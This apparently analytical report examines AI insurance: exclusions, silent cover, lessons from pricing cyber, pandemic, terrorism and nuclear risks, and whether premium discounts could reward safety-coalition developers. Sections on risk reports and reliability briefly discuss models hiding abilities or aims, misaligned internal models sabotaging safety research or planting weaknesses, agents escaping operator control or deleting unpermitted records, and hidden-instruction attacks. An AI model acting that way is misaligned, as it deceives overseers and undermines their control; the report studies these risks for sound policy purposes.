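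ISO's AI exclusions are optional, and RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, and according to CSIS, state regulators had approved a similar share of exclusion requests by April, but neither figure measures the share of policies that exclude AI.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It bars claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. RAND found that it also extends to developing AI, training staff to use it, dealing with AI vendors and complying with AI laws. A policy with this exclusion wouldn't pay if investors sued a company's executives for exaggerating what its AI could do or for failing to disclose that the company used AI.

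Leung and colleagues coded Berkley's exclusion as applying to 39 of the 55 threats and Verisk's to only three. The gap is partly due to their coding rule, which counts only threats that the public wording captures directly. Verisk's exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and a court that read that phrase literally could apply the exclusion to many more threats. PYMNTS notes that courts haven't settled how broadly such exclusions apply.

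Insurers can also reduce cover without adding an explicit AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick advises policyholders to look for changes in definitions, the standard policy form and the application questions. A company might renew what looks like the same policy and find out after a loss that a new definition excludes its AI system.

### AI losses inside ordinary policies

Most insurers have neither covered nor excluded AI. RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them and those that say nothing, and found that the last group was the largest. It identified the excluding insurers from documents filed with state regulators and inferred the silent group by elimination. It found no standalone AI policies in those filings, but some may have existed, because specialist insurers often sell through a part of the market that doesn't have to file its policies in the same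 way.

RAND's finding is compatible with the matrix, where only 8.9% of cells are silent, because the two studies count different things. Leung and colleagues give "standard cyber" a single column, although AIG, Chubb, Beazley, Travelers and many others sell it, and give separate columns to small specialists such as Testudo. RAND compares insurers, so its result is a better guide to what an ordinary business is likely to have.

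A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover harm caused by AI. Abraham and Sharkey argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already do. RAND's researchers agree that such policies may pay, but add that their silence about AI makes disputes more likely. For example, if an AI system gives a builder the wrong load for a beam and the floor collapses, the policyholder may expect its liability insurer to pay for the injuries, while the insurer may reply that it never agreed to insure an AI's engineering advice.

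Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's business insurance arm, warned in November 2026 that recorded AI losses understate the true total. Its announcement, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), describes claims worth millions of euros, including some over accidents allegedly caused by defective AI safety systems in vehicles and shareholder lawsuits over executives' statements about AI. Allianz estimates that such cases could easily cost insurers about $100 million in total.

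Insurers may file AI-related losses under existing types of cover, such as a crash under product liability, a shareholder suit under directors' liability or a deepfake theft under crime. Allianz says AI wouldn't rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers based on current claims data, but AI rose from tenth to second in its 2026 survey of business risks. Its report adds that most insurers aren't set up to track AI-related claims (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

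This makes the low ranking weak evidence that AI losses are small, but it doesn't show that they are large. Businesses may rank AI second because of news coverage as well as experience, and insurers benefit when customers worry about a risk that insurers can cover. Allianz's $100 million also comes from ordinary accidents and lawsuits, and is only a tenth of SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage.

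AIUC estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent policies and is "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells policies that name AI risks, so it would gain if customers stopped relying on silent ones. The estimate is also of exposure rather than expected loss. An insurer with $90 million of silent limits and $10 million of AI-specific limits has 90% of its exposure in silent policies, even if nearly all its claims come from the AI-specific ones.

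Silent cover makes prices harder to interpret. Suppose a business pays $20,000 for general liability insurance and AI adds $400 a year to its expected claims. The premium may already include some of that $400 if insurers recorded earlier AI claims as ordinary accidents, but it may include none if the AI risk is new. An outsider who sees only the $20,000 can't tell how much of it covers AI. When many insurers raise prices after several bad years, they may be responding to AI losses without knowing it.

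### What outsiders can learn from an exclusion

An insurer has a reason to exclude a risk when

premium customers would pay for it < expected claims + cost of capital + cost of assessing the risk

An insurer can have reason to exclude AI because the risk is large, or because the risk is small but hard to measure. Suppose AI might add anywhere from $20 to $3,000 a year to the expected claims on a policy with a $10,000 premium. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, over two-thirds of businesses said they would pay at least 10% more for AI cover. An extra 10% on this policy would bring the insurer $1,000. If finding the true figure would cost $1,500 per customer, the insurer might exclude AI even if the expected claims are only $20. An insurer that knew they were $3,000 would file the same exclusion.

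Insurers often cite uncertainty as their reason for excluding AI. In *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*, Wilkins reports that three large insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude it, and quotes the complaint that AI is "too much of a black box." That complaint is a reason to doubt any estimate of the risk, including a high one.

Leung and colleagues describe other exclusions, in policies for architects and engineers, that cite Stanford research that found hallucination rates of 20–33% and 58–88%. Those rates come from studies of legal and general-purpose AI tools, so they are weak evidence about how often AI makes mistakes in building plans.

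Regulators' approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer may never do so. *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, one of the insurers that sought permission, said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. An insurer can file early so that the wording is ready if losses rise.

A risk that some policies exclude can still be insurable. Three of the exclusions in the matrix apply to drift, for example, but seven other products cover it. An insurer may exclude AI from a general policy because it can't examine every customer's models, and a specialist may then sell that cover after assessing customers' models one at a time. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that Chubb is among the large insurers that received approval to exclude AI. But Chubb's guide for risk managers describes AI as multiplying risks that insurers already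 cover, such as fraud and negligent advice.

An exclusion is therefore reasonable evidence that an insurer thinks a risk isn't worth covering in that policy at the current price. Broad wording like Berkley's doesn't show which part of the risk worried the insurer, since it excludes both a biological attack and an exaggerated press release. Standard wording also applies equally to careful and careless developers.

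## Whether insurers can price catastrophes without loss records

Insurers often exclude AI because they can't estimate what it might cost them. Yet they have sold cover against several other kinds of disaster with few past claims to guide them. An appendix to Trout's December 2025 paper examines how well they priced the risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism.

His main measure is the loss ratio, which insurers usually aim to keep at 40–60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had an unusually bad year, while one below 40% suggests that they charged too much and may lose customers.

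### Cyberattacks

Cyber insurers knew that one attack could hit thousands of policyholders, but not how much it would cost. The table shows the estimates that Trout collected. Some are for invented scenarios, and others are probable maximum losses, which insurers expect to exceed only once in, say, 100 or 250 years.

| Year | What the estimate measures | Area | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured losses, probable maximum loss (no stated period) | World | £20 billion |
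| 2015 | Economic losses over five years, scenarios | United States | $1,024 billion |
| 2018 | Economic losses, once in 100 years | World financial sector | $270–350 billion |
| 2019 | Insured losses, scenarios | United States | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | Insured losses, scenarios | United Kingdom | £29 billion |
| 2023 | Economic losses over five years, scenarios | United States | $1,100 billion |
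| 2023 | Insured losses, once in 250 years | United States | $30 billion |

The highest American figure is 46 times the lowest, but the figures measure different things. Insured losses leave out damage that no policy covers, and the five-year totals include slower economic growth. Trout thinks comparable estimates may differ by no more than a factor of ten. Even a tenfold difference is large for an insurer. For a once-in-100-years attack, its expected annual loss is $300,000 if the attack would cost it $30 million, and $3 million if the attack would cost it $300 million.

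In 2017, the WannaCry cyberattack caused about $60 million of insured losses and the NotPetya cyberattack about $3 billion. The cyber insurance loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout concludes that insurers had successfully allowed for attacks of this size. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports suggest it didn't lead to large price increases either.

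The 32.4% loss ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. By Trout's standard, it is low enough to suggest insurers were overcharging. It also can't include most of the cost of NotPetya. At that ratio, $3 billion of claims would require more than $9 billion in cyber premiums, several times what the American market collected that year. The drug company Merck claimed its $1.4 billion loss under property insurance, so it wouldn't appear in a cyber loss ratio.

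The exclusions and low limits in cyber policies helped too, as Trout acknowledges. A policy that excludes attacks on the power grid can have a good loss ratio even if its insurer has no idea how likely such an attack is. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 was serious for the US government, but it cost insurers little because most of the damage was uninsured.

An average can also hide heavy losses at individual insurers, so Trout looked at those that write the largest and most complex cyber policies. From 2015 to 2017, only about one in 20 had a loss ratio above 100%. Even the worst of these insurers rarely exceeded 130%, and they typically recovered within a year or two. This is good evidence that cyber insurers could set premiums high enough to survive. It doesn't show, and Trout doesn't claim, that they charged careless customers more than careful ones.

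Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, when criminals exploited people's fear and the weak security of home working. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels, which supports his explanation. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic began, so at least part of the increase came from a risk that insurers already knew about and had underpriced.

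### Pandemics

Life insurers expected a pandemic sooner or later. They used records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread to estimate how many extra deaths one might cause, and European rules required them to hold capital for that risk. Trout reports that they fared fairly well during COVID-19, though he gives no loss ratio.

Property insurers were much less prepared. Many sold business interruption cover, which replaces a company's income when it has to stop work. A restaurant might buy it in case of a kitchen fire. In 2020 supply chains failed and governments closed restaurants that had suffered no damage, and the owners claimed for months of lost income. Many insurers believed their wording excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

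The insurance industry was familiar with the danger of a pandemic, but property insurers did not foresee how one would lead to claims through long lockdowns and restrictions on business. Cyber insurers also did not foresee the effects of home working.

### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers didn't react much. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, more than any previous event in the history of insurance.

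As well as excluding terrorism, insurers raised their prices sharply after the attacks. The premium rate at O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold, though the danger to the airport probably hadn't grown that much in a few months. The old price was low because insurers had hardly considered the risk, and the new one reflected their shortage of capital as well as their opinion of the danger.

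Several firms now sell models of terrorism risk. Underwriters have told researchers that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

### Nuclear accidents and the inspector's surcharge

Nuclear insurers began with no record of commercial accidents. After the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, they pooled their capital in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. The business has been profitable, and the pool's members now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests that they are more confident in their estimates. They are still cautious about the size of the risk, and the most they will cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

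The pool's engineers inspect each insured site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium:

premium = basic premium × (1 + surcharge)

Suppose a plant's basic premium is $1 million a year (the amounts here are invented). The engineers find that its operator has skipped tests of the backup generators, and the new rating adds a 15% surcharge. The operator pays $1.15 million a year until it fixes the problem and a later inspection removes the surcharge. The pool shares its inspection reports and recommendations with operators, so they know what to fix.

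The pool's ratings agree fairly well with reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a private safety index kept by INPO, the industry's inspection body. The pool therefore seems able to tell well-run plants from badly run ones, which cyber insurers mostly couldn't do with their questionnaires. But this agreement doesn't prove that any of the three bodies can predict accidents, because serious accidents are too rare to check the ratings against and all three could overlook the same flaw.

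Trout also cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from nuclear premiums to the accident rate that insurers seemed to assume. In a simple version of the calculation, a policy pays $100 million after a serious accident, and $250,000 of the yearly premium is for that risk:

$250,000 ÷ $100 million = 1 in 400

The study estimated about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The US government's 1975 Rasmussen Report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers had been more accurate.

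This is Trout's best evidence that a price can contain information about a catastrophe, but insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, he notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to avoid the winner's curse. When several insurers compete for a customer, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk tends to win, and that estimate is the most likely to be too low. An insurer that believed the accident rate was one in 2,000, but charged five times the expected loss to be safe, would have appeared to believe the rate was one in 400.

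The insurers' figure also became outdated. At one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, about 100 American reactors would have had roughly ten in 40 years. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, so the rate must have fallen well below what the old premiums implied.

### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout concludes that insurers price "known unknowns" competently. These are risks they recognise but can't measure well, such as large cyberattacks, nuclear accidents and the extra deaths in a pandemic. Insurers fail badly with "unknown unknowns", risks they have never considered. His examples are the effects of COVID-19 on cyber and business interruption insurance, and terrorism on the scale of 11 September. He adds that governments, markets and other businesses didn't foresee these events either.

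The distinction is useful but easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Insurers knew about terrorism and had paid for earlier attacks, so Trout can count 11 September as unrecognised only because they hadn't imagined an attack so large. A narrower conclusion fits all four histories better: knowing about a danger wasn't enough, but insurers did tolerably well when they had also worked out how an event would lead to claims and roughly how large those claims could be.

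Four cases that Trout chose himself can't show how often insurers succeed. He leaves out asbestos, which cost liability insurers tens of billions of dollars, often decades after they had sold the policies. He also judges the four cases by different evidence, giving detailed loss ratios for cyber insurance but none for life, nuclear or terrorism insurance.

Loss ratios are a poor test of how well insurers price rare disasters, because an insurer that charges nothing for a once-in-50-years disaster will look competent in most years. For example, American insurers covered terrorism for free before the September 11 attacks, and in August 2001 that would have looked like a sound decision.

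### What insurers use instead of claims

Insurers with few past claims often start with a scenario, in which experts describe a specific disaster in detail and work out which policyholders would lose money. For example, a 2015 Lloyd's study estimated losses of up to $1,024 billion from a hypothetical cyberattack on the American power grid. A scenario can help an insurer find policies that would all pay out at once, but it doesn't show how likely the disaster is.

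To estimate the probability, insurers can analyse the causes. They divide an accident into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in 100, and its operators fail to restore cooling one time in 20. The yearly chance of a meltdown is

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1 in 20,000

The Rasmussen Report used this general method. Engineers can test generators and time operators in drills, so they have some evidence for each number even if no reactor has ever melted down.

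The method works only if the analysts think of every important cause. Suppose one in 40 of the storms that cut the power also floods the generators and stops the operators from reaching the pumps. That sequence alone has a yearly chance of

1/10 × 1/40 = 1 in 400

A single omission has made the estimate 50 times too low. These figures are invented to match the two historical estimates, and the real difference had other causes. But the example shows why inspection matters, because an engineer who visited the plant might notice that the generators were in the basement, and better tests of the generators wouldn't reveal the omission.

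Experts have to judge whatever the tests can't show, including which scenarios to consider, how likely events are that have never happened, and how much to add for mistakes in the analysis.

### Applying these methods to AI misuse

Safety researchers have written about misuse and loss of control for years, and insurers know enough about both to exclude them from coverage, so neither is an unknown unknown. Trout's distinction therefore implies that insurers should be able to price them tolerably well. Under the narrower conclusion, that depends on whether anyone can trace how these risks would lead to claims.

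For a biological attack, an insurer could multiply the number of people who try in a year, the chance that each gets useful help past the model's safeguards, and the chance that this help leads to a successful attack. The table uses invented ranges.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of getting useful help | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 0.1% | 1% |
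| Yearly chance of a successful attack | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Each of the three steps is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. For a policy with a limit of $300 million, expected claims could be from $3,000 to $3 million a year. Testing the model's safeguards could narrow the range for only the second step.

An insurer could still sell the policy by charging for the worst case. Trout expects a $300 million catastrophe policy to cost $18–30 million a year, and much of that would probably be a charge for uncertainty. Such a premium might keep the insurer solvent, but outsiders could learn little from it about the actual danger.

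### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

For loss of control, an insurer can look at one developer's own analysis of the causes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning they act on aims their developers didn't intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that if such misalignment exists, Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm.

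This argument resembles the nuclear calculation but uses words instead of numbers. An insurer would have to decide whether a "low" risk means one in 100 or one in 10,000. The steps may also depend on one another. A model that is good at hiding its abilities could also be good at hiding its aims, much as one storm can disable several backups. The argument also depends on the claim that Anthropic's account of the ways things could go wrong is sufficient, and a mistake there would be like the flooded generators.

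METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

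If a safety assessment would probably reach the same answer for a safe model and a dangerous one, an insurer shouldn't change the premium much because of it. And if a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, the evidence that it is safe doesn't apply to a stronger model the developer builds later.

The review was also less thorough than an engineer's visit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer using only public documents would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

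METR has since had more access, for a related assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An insurer could presumably see such evidence under a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders would then have to take the insurer's price on trust. Access didn't settle the question for METR either, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

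METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Expert reviewers can challenge a developer's reasoning, which a questionnaire doesn't allow, but they still can't supply a probability.

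Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, calls the science of loss of control "nascent". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that developers' claims are too imprecise to verify. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster. Munich Re's policies last a year, so an insurer that sold catastrophe cover on the same terms would be pricing risk further ahead than Cotra thinks experts can judge.

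Other critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An insurer would be more independent because it would have its own money at stake and could refuse to renew a policy, but it would probably have to hire from the same small group of experts.

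Nuclear insurers can compare plants because the same engineers inspect all of them. The closest equivalent for AI so far is METR's pilot assessment, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR or an insurer repeated such assessments with the same methods, they might show which developer was more careful before anyone could say how likely a catastrophe was. An insurer could then add a surcharge for weak safeguards, as the nuclear pool does, though it would still have to guess the basic premium.

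## Whether lower premiums could reward developers for joining a safety agreement

Suppose insurers learned to tell careful developers from careless ones and offered members of a safety coalition 20% off their premiums. The discount could persuade a developer to join only if the developer bought that kind of insurance and would save enough to change its plans. Insurers would also have to require the agreement's safety practices as a condition of the discount, because otherwise a developer could get it without adopting them.

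### Who buys which cover

Performance guarantees mostly go to companies that sell AI applications. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* describes a warranty for vendors whose customers want a performance promise in the contract, and a liability policy for both developers and users of AI. The vendors quoted on the page include Private AI, whose software removes identifying details from data, and Accend, which sells risk assessments based on a large language model. Neither these vendors nor Munich Re's published clients are frontier developers.

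If another company supplies Accend's language model, that company decides how to test the model for dangerous abilities and how to protect it from theft. A discount on Accend's warranty would save money for Accend but not for the supplier.

Frontier developers buy other kinds of insurance, and Trout considers three especially relevant. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a customer sued because an AI agent put a bug in the customer's code. General liability insurance might pay if an AI system inside a physical product injured someone. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security hole. Insurance brokers generally expect these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far.

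The same policies would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single error. If a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits and the policy has a $5 million limit per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 together.

The best public figure for a frontier developer's cover comes from an October 2025 *Financial Times* report. According to Insurance Journal (2025), people familiar with OpenAI's policy told the newspaper that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Another person said the amount was significantly lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of what the lawsuits against OpenAI could cost. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who later co-wrote *Underwriting the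 Agent Economy*, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

OpenAI therefore considered self-insurance, setting aside its own money for future losses, and discussed creating a captive insurer. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) says OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times the disputed $300 million. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, though EconoFact notes that nobody outside the company knows how much it paid directly.

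A year later, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could cause (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also disclosed rising costs for insuring directors and officers, and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without any maximum (Sellers). A developer that has made such a promise must pay any of those losses that its insurers don't cover.

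It isn't clear how many frontier developers insure their models' liability through captives. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes a boom in captives, but these cover physical risks to data centres. If a developer insured its models' liability this way, a discount would only move money between the developer and its own subsidiary. However, captives can buy reinsurance, and a reinsurer that charged less to cover coalition members would save those developers money.

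### What a 20% discount is worth

Since insurers don't publish premium rates for performance guarantees, the closest guide is Trout's range of 0.3–3% of the coverage limit for technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers somewhat similar failures. At 3%, a guarantee with a $50 million limit would cost $1.5 million a year, and a 20% discount would save $300,000. On Trout's $300 million catastrophe policy, which would cost $18–30 million, the same discount would save $3.6–6 million.

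These sums are tiny for a frontier developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) links to a report giving Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.286 billion, or about $90 million a day. The table shows how long the company took, on average, to take in revenue equal to the saving from each discount. The last row uses the $2 billion limit from Trout's narrow mandate.

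| Policy | Yearly premium | 20% discount | Time for Anthropic to earn the same revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million guarantee at 3% | $1.5 million | $300,000 | 5 minutes |
| $300 million catastrophe policy at 6% | $18 million | $3.6 million | 58 minutes |
| $300 million catastrophe policy at 10% | $30 million | $6 million | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| $2 billion catastrophe policy at 10% | $200 million | $40 million | 11 hours |

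Comparing the discount with revenue exaggerates the gap a little, because a saving on insurance goes straight to profit while most revenue pays for costs. It is better to compare the discount with what a developer might have to give up under a safety agreement. Suppose the agreement requires an extra month of testing before a release. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, and half of that increase was profit, the delay would cost about $4.5 million a day, or about $135 million for the month. The $6 million discount would cover about 32 hours of the delay.

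The real cost could be higher. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model could damage its competitive position and customer relationships. Developers sometimes delay models anyway. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. An hour or two of revenue is unlikely to have influenced that decision much.

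A discount would matter more to a smaller company. Trout puts the Canadian developer Cohere's yearly revenue at about $100 million in May 2025. A $6 million saving would have been 6% of that, but the remaining $24 million premium would have been nearly a quarter, so Cohere probably wouldn't have bought the policy. The discount therefore has the least effect on the largest developers, which a coalition most needs.

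A lower premium could still pay for cheap precautions. If writing up incidents and sharing them with other members costs a developer $200,000 a year, even the $300,000 saving covers it. An insurer could reasonably offer a discount for incident sharing, but would need a stronger incentive to get a developer to postpone a release.

### Why an insurer would offer the discount

An insurer can't keep giving members of a safety agreement a discount unless they cost less to insure. Suppose ten developers each cost $1 million a year to insure, and five of them are members. To reward membership, an insurer charges each member $800,000 and each non-member $1.2 million, and breaks even. A rival then offers the non-members the same cover for $1.1 million each, and they leave. The first insurer now collects $4 million from the members and spends $5 million on them, so it has to end the discount.

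Insurers would usually have no reason to discount an accuracy guarantee for a developer that joins a safety agreement, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't change how often it misreads an invoice.

Catastrophe cover could be discounted more, but part of the discount would reward openness rather than safety. Suppose a $300 million policy costs $24 million a year, and the insurer's best guess is a 1% yearly chance of paying the full limit. Its expected claims are $3 million, and the other $21 million pays for capital, expenses and the chance that the guess is wrong. If joining the coalition halves the risk, expected claims fall by $1.5 million, which is only about 6% of the premium. To offer a 20% discount, the insurer would also have to cut its other charges by $3.3 million.

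An insurer might offer members of a safety agreement lower premiums if membership gave it better evidence, such as test results from every member, because it would then need to charge less for uncertainty. A developer could therefore earn some of the discount without making its models any safer. The evidence would still help the insurer spot a dangerous developer, but outsiders shouldn't mistake the whole discount for a measured fall in risk.

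Insurers could influence developers more by refusing cover than by changing its price. Trout says general liability and cyber policies are practically a requirement for developers that want to sell to large businesses. If insurers required certain safeguards before selling those policies, a developer that lacked the safeguards could lose contracts worth far more than any discount. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain AI standards when they assess customers, and possibly make some of those standards a minimum requirement. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

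An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that stays out of the agreement, but another insurer may want the business, and a company as rich as Microsoft could instead cover its customers through a captive, an insurer it owns. The nuclear mutual that requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is in a stronger position because it can set the same rule for everyone it insures.

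### Pressure from business customers

Insurance could also influence frontier developers through their customers. When a business insists on insured products, its vendors have to get guarantees, so they look for models that are cheap to insure. Suppose a vendor can build its contract-review software on either of two models. An insurer quotes $100,000 a year for a guarantee with the first model and $60,000 with the second, because the second misreads fewer dates. The vendor chooses the second model, and the developer of the first loses all of the vendor's business.

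Customers' insurance requirements could affect a developer's income far more than a premium discount would. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would earn about $33 billion a year. If those requirements moved 1% of that to or from a competitor, Anthropic would lose or gain about $326 million, or 54 times the $6 million discount.

Some evidence suggests that customers care about insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI, and another in which about 60% admitted slowing their use of AI because they worried about errors. But a company that wants insurance may still buy a good product without it, and neither figure measures how many would refuse.

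Vendors' accounts also suggest this. Private AI's chief executive says Armilla's warranty has been "a powerful asset in sales cycles", and Accend's co-founder says an Armilla assessment met a large financial technology company's demand for an independent audit. Armilla chose these testimonials for its website, so they don't show how often a warranty changes a customer's mind.

Customers would mainly reward reliability, because unreliability costs them money. Trout argues that insurance has the least to add here, because customers already press developers to prevent such accidents.

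Studies of pollution insurance fit Trout's argument. The studies he cites on frequent, minor pollution found that insurance sometimes made firms pollute more, or at best reduced harm slightly. Studies of disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks found that insurance reduced harm. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because an oil company can usually check its tanks more easily than an AI developer can rule out misuse.

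### When reliability helps to prevent catastrophes

Some improvements to AI agents would please customers and also reduce catastrophic risk. A business doesn't want its agent to delete records it had no permission to touch, and an agent that respects permissions is also less likely to escape its operators' control. Protection against hidden instructions serves both purposes too, because an attacker could use such instructions to steal one company's data or to take over thousands of agents. If insurers charged less for agents that respected permissions and resisted hidden instructions, developers would have a commercial reason to work on problems that matter to the coalition.

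Other precautions make a product worse for some customers. Suppose a vendor sells an AI assistant to biology laboratories and guarantees useful answers to at least 97% of questions. The model gives a useful answer 98.5% of the time, but a filter against biological weapons wrongly blocks 2% of harmless questions. The share of useful answers becomes

98% × 98.5% ≈ 96.5%

The vendor now misses its guarantee, and could meet it again by switching the filter off. The contract could remove this incentive by not counting refusals as errors, but then the laboratories would get no compensation for refusals. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5, when employees preferred the version that had skipped exercises in respecting boundaries.

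Progress in AI can also reduce errors while increasing danger. A model that understands biology better makes fewer mistakes in a laboratory and may give more useful help to an attacker. Trout and colleagues report that agents have become more accurate, but their abilities are improving faster than their consistency and predictability. They think the worst incidents are becoming more severe as a result. An insurer that looked only at the average number of errors could lower its premiums while the possible damage grew.

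Customers would overlook other precautions because they never see the problems those precautions address. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the company's warning about models it uses internally to write code and do safety research. If such a model were misaligned, it could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in later models. A vendor's guarantee on today's product wouldn't cover this harm, so insurance would give the vendor no reason to ask about it.

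If insurers exclude failures at model providers for now, as Trout and colleagues advise, developers might face even less pressure. A vendor with this exclusion would get no discount for choosing a provider with better precautions against a major outage.

### Mistaking "insured" for "safe"

A customer who sees that a product is insured may assume that someone has checked it for every serious danger. On its page, Armilla shows a shield above the word "GUARANTEED" and promises to raise buyers' confidence in an AI system's reliability. A hospital manager who sees such a badge might skip the hospital's own tests, though the guarantee covers only how accurately the product transcribes conversations. If the coalition gave its name to a discount on the guarantee, the guarantee would seem to cover even more.

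In a testimonial, SkyHive's technology chief says Armilla's certification and warranty highlighted the performance and fairness of the company's models, and fitted the "commitment to ethical and responsible AI" of SkyHive's acquirer. The connection is reasonable because fairness is part of responsible AI, but a reader could easily think Armilla had examined much more than performance and fairness.

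Insurance professionals may be too confident as well. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The questions and companies differed, so this doesn't prove the underwriters wrong, but it is a reason not to treat a policy as proof of good management.

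Insurers can reasonably reply that a performance guarantee states exactly what it covers, which makes it harder to misunderstand than a broad promise. A customer who reads a guarantee that a system will catch "at least 98% of fraudulent transactions" learns more than one who reads that a vendor is committed to safe AI, and receives money if the system falls short.

This works for the customer who signs the contract and has a lawyer to read it, but not for a patient, journalist or politician who sees only the badge. Printing the promise next to the badge would be a simple remedy, for example "Insured for transcription accuracy; not assessed for misuse or loss of control". Vendors may resist the second half, but an insurer could require that wording as a condition of using the badge.

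### What a useful discount would require

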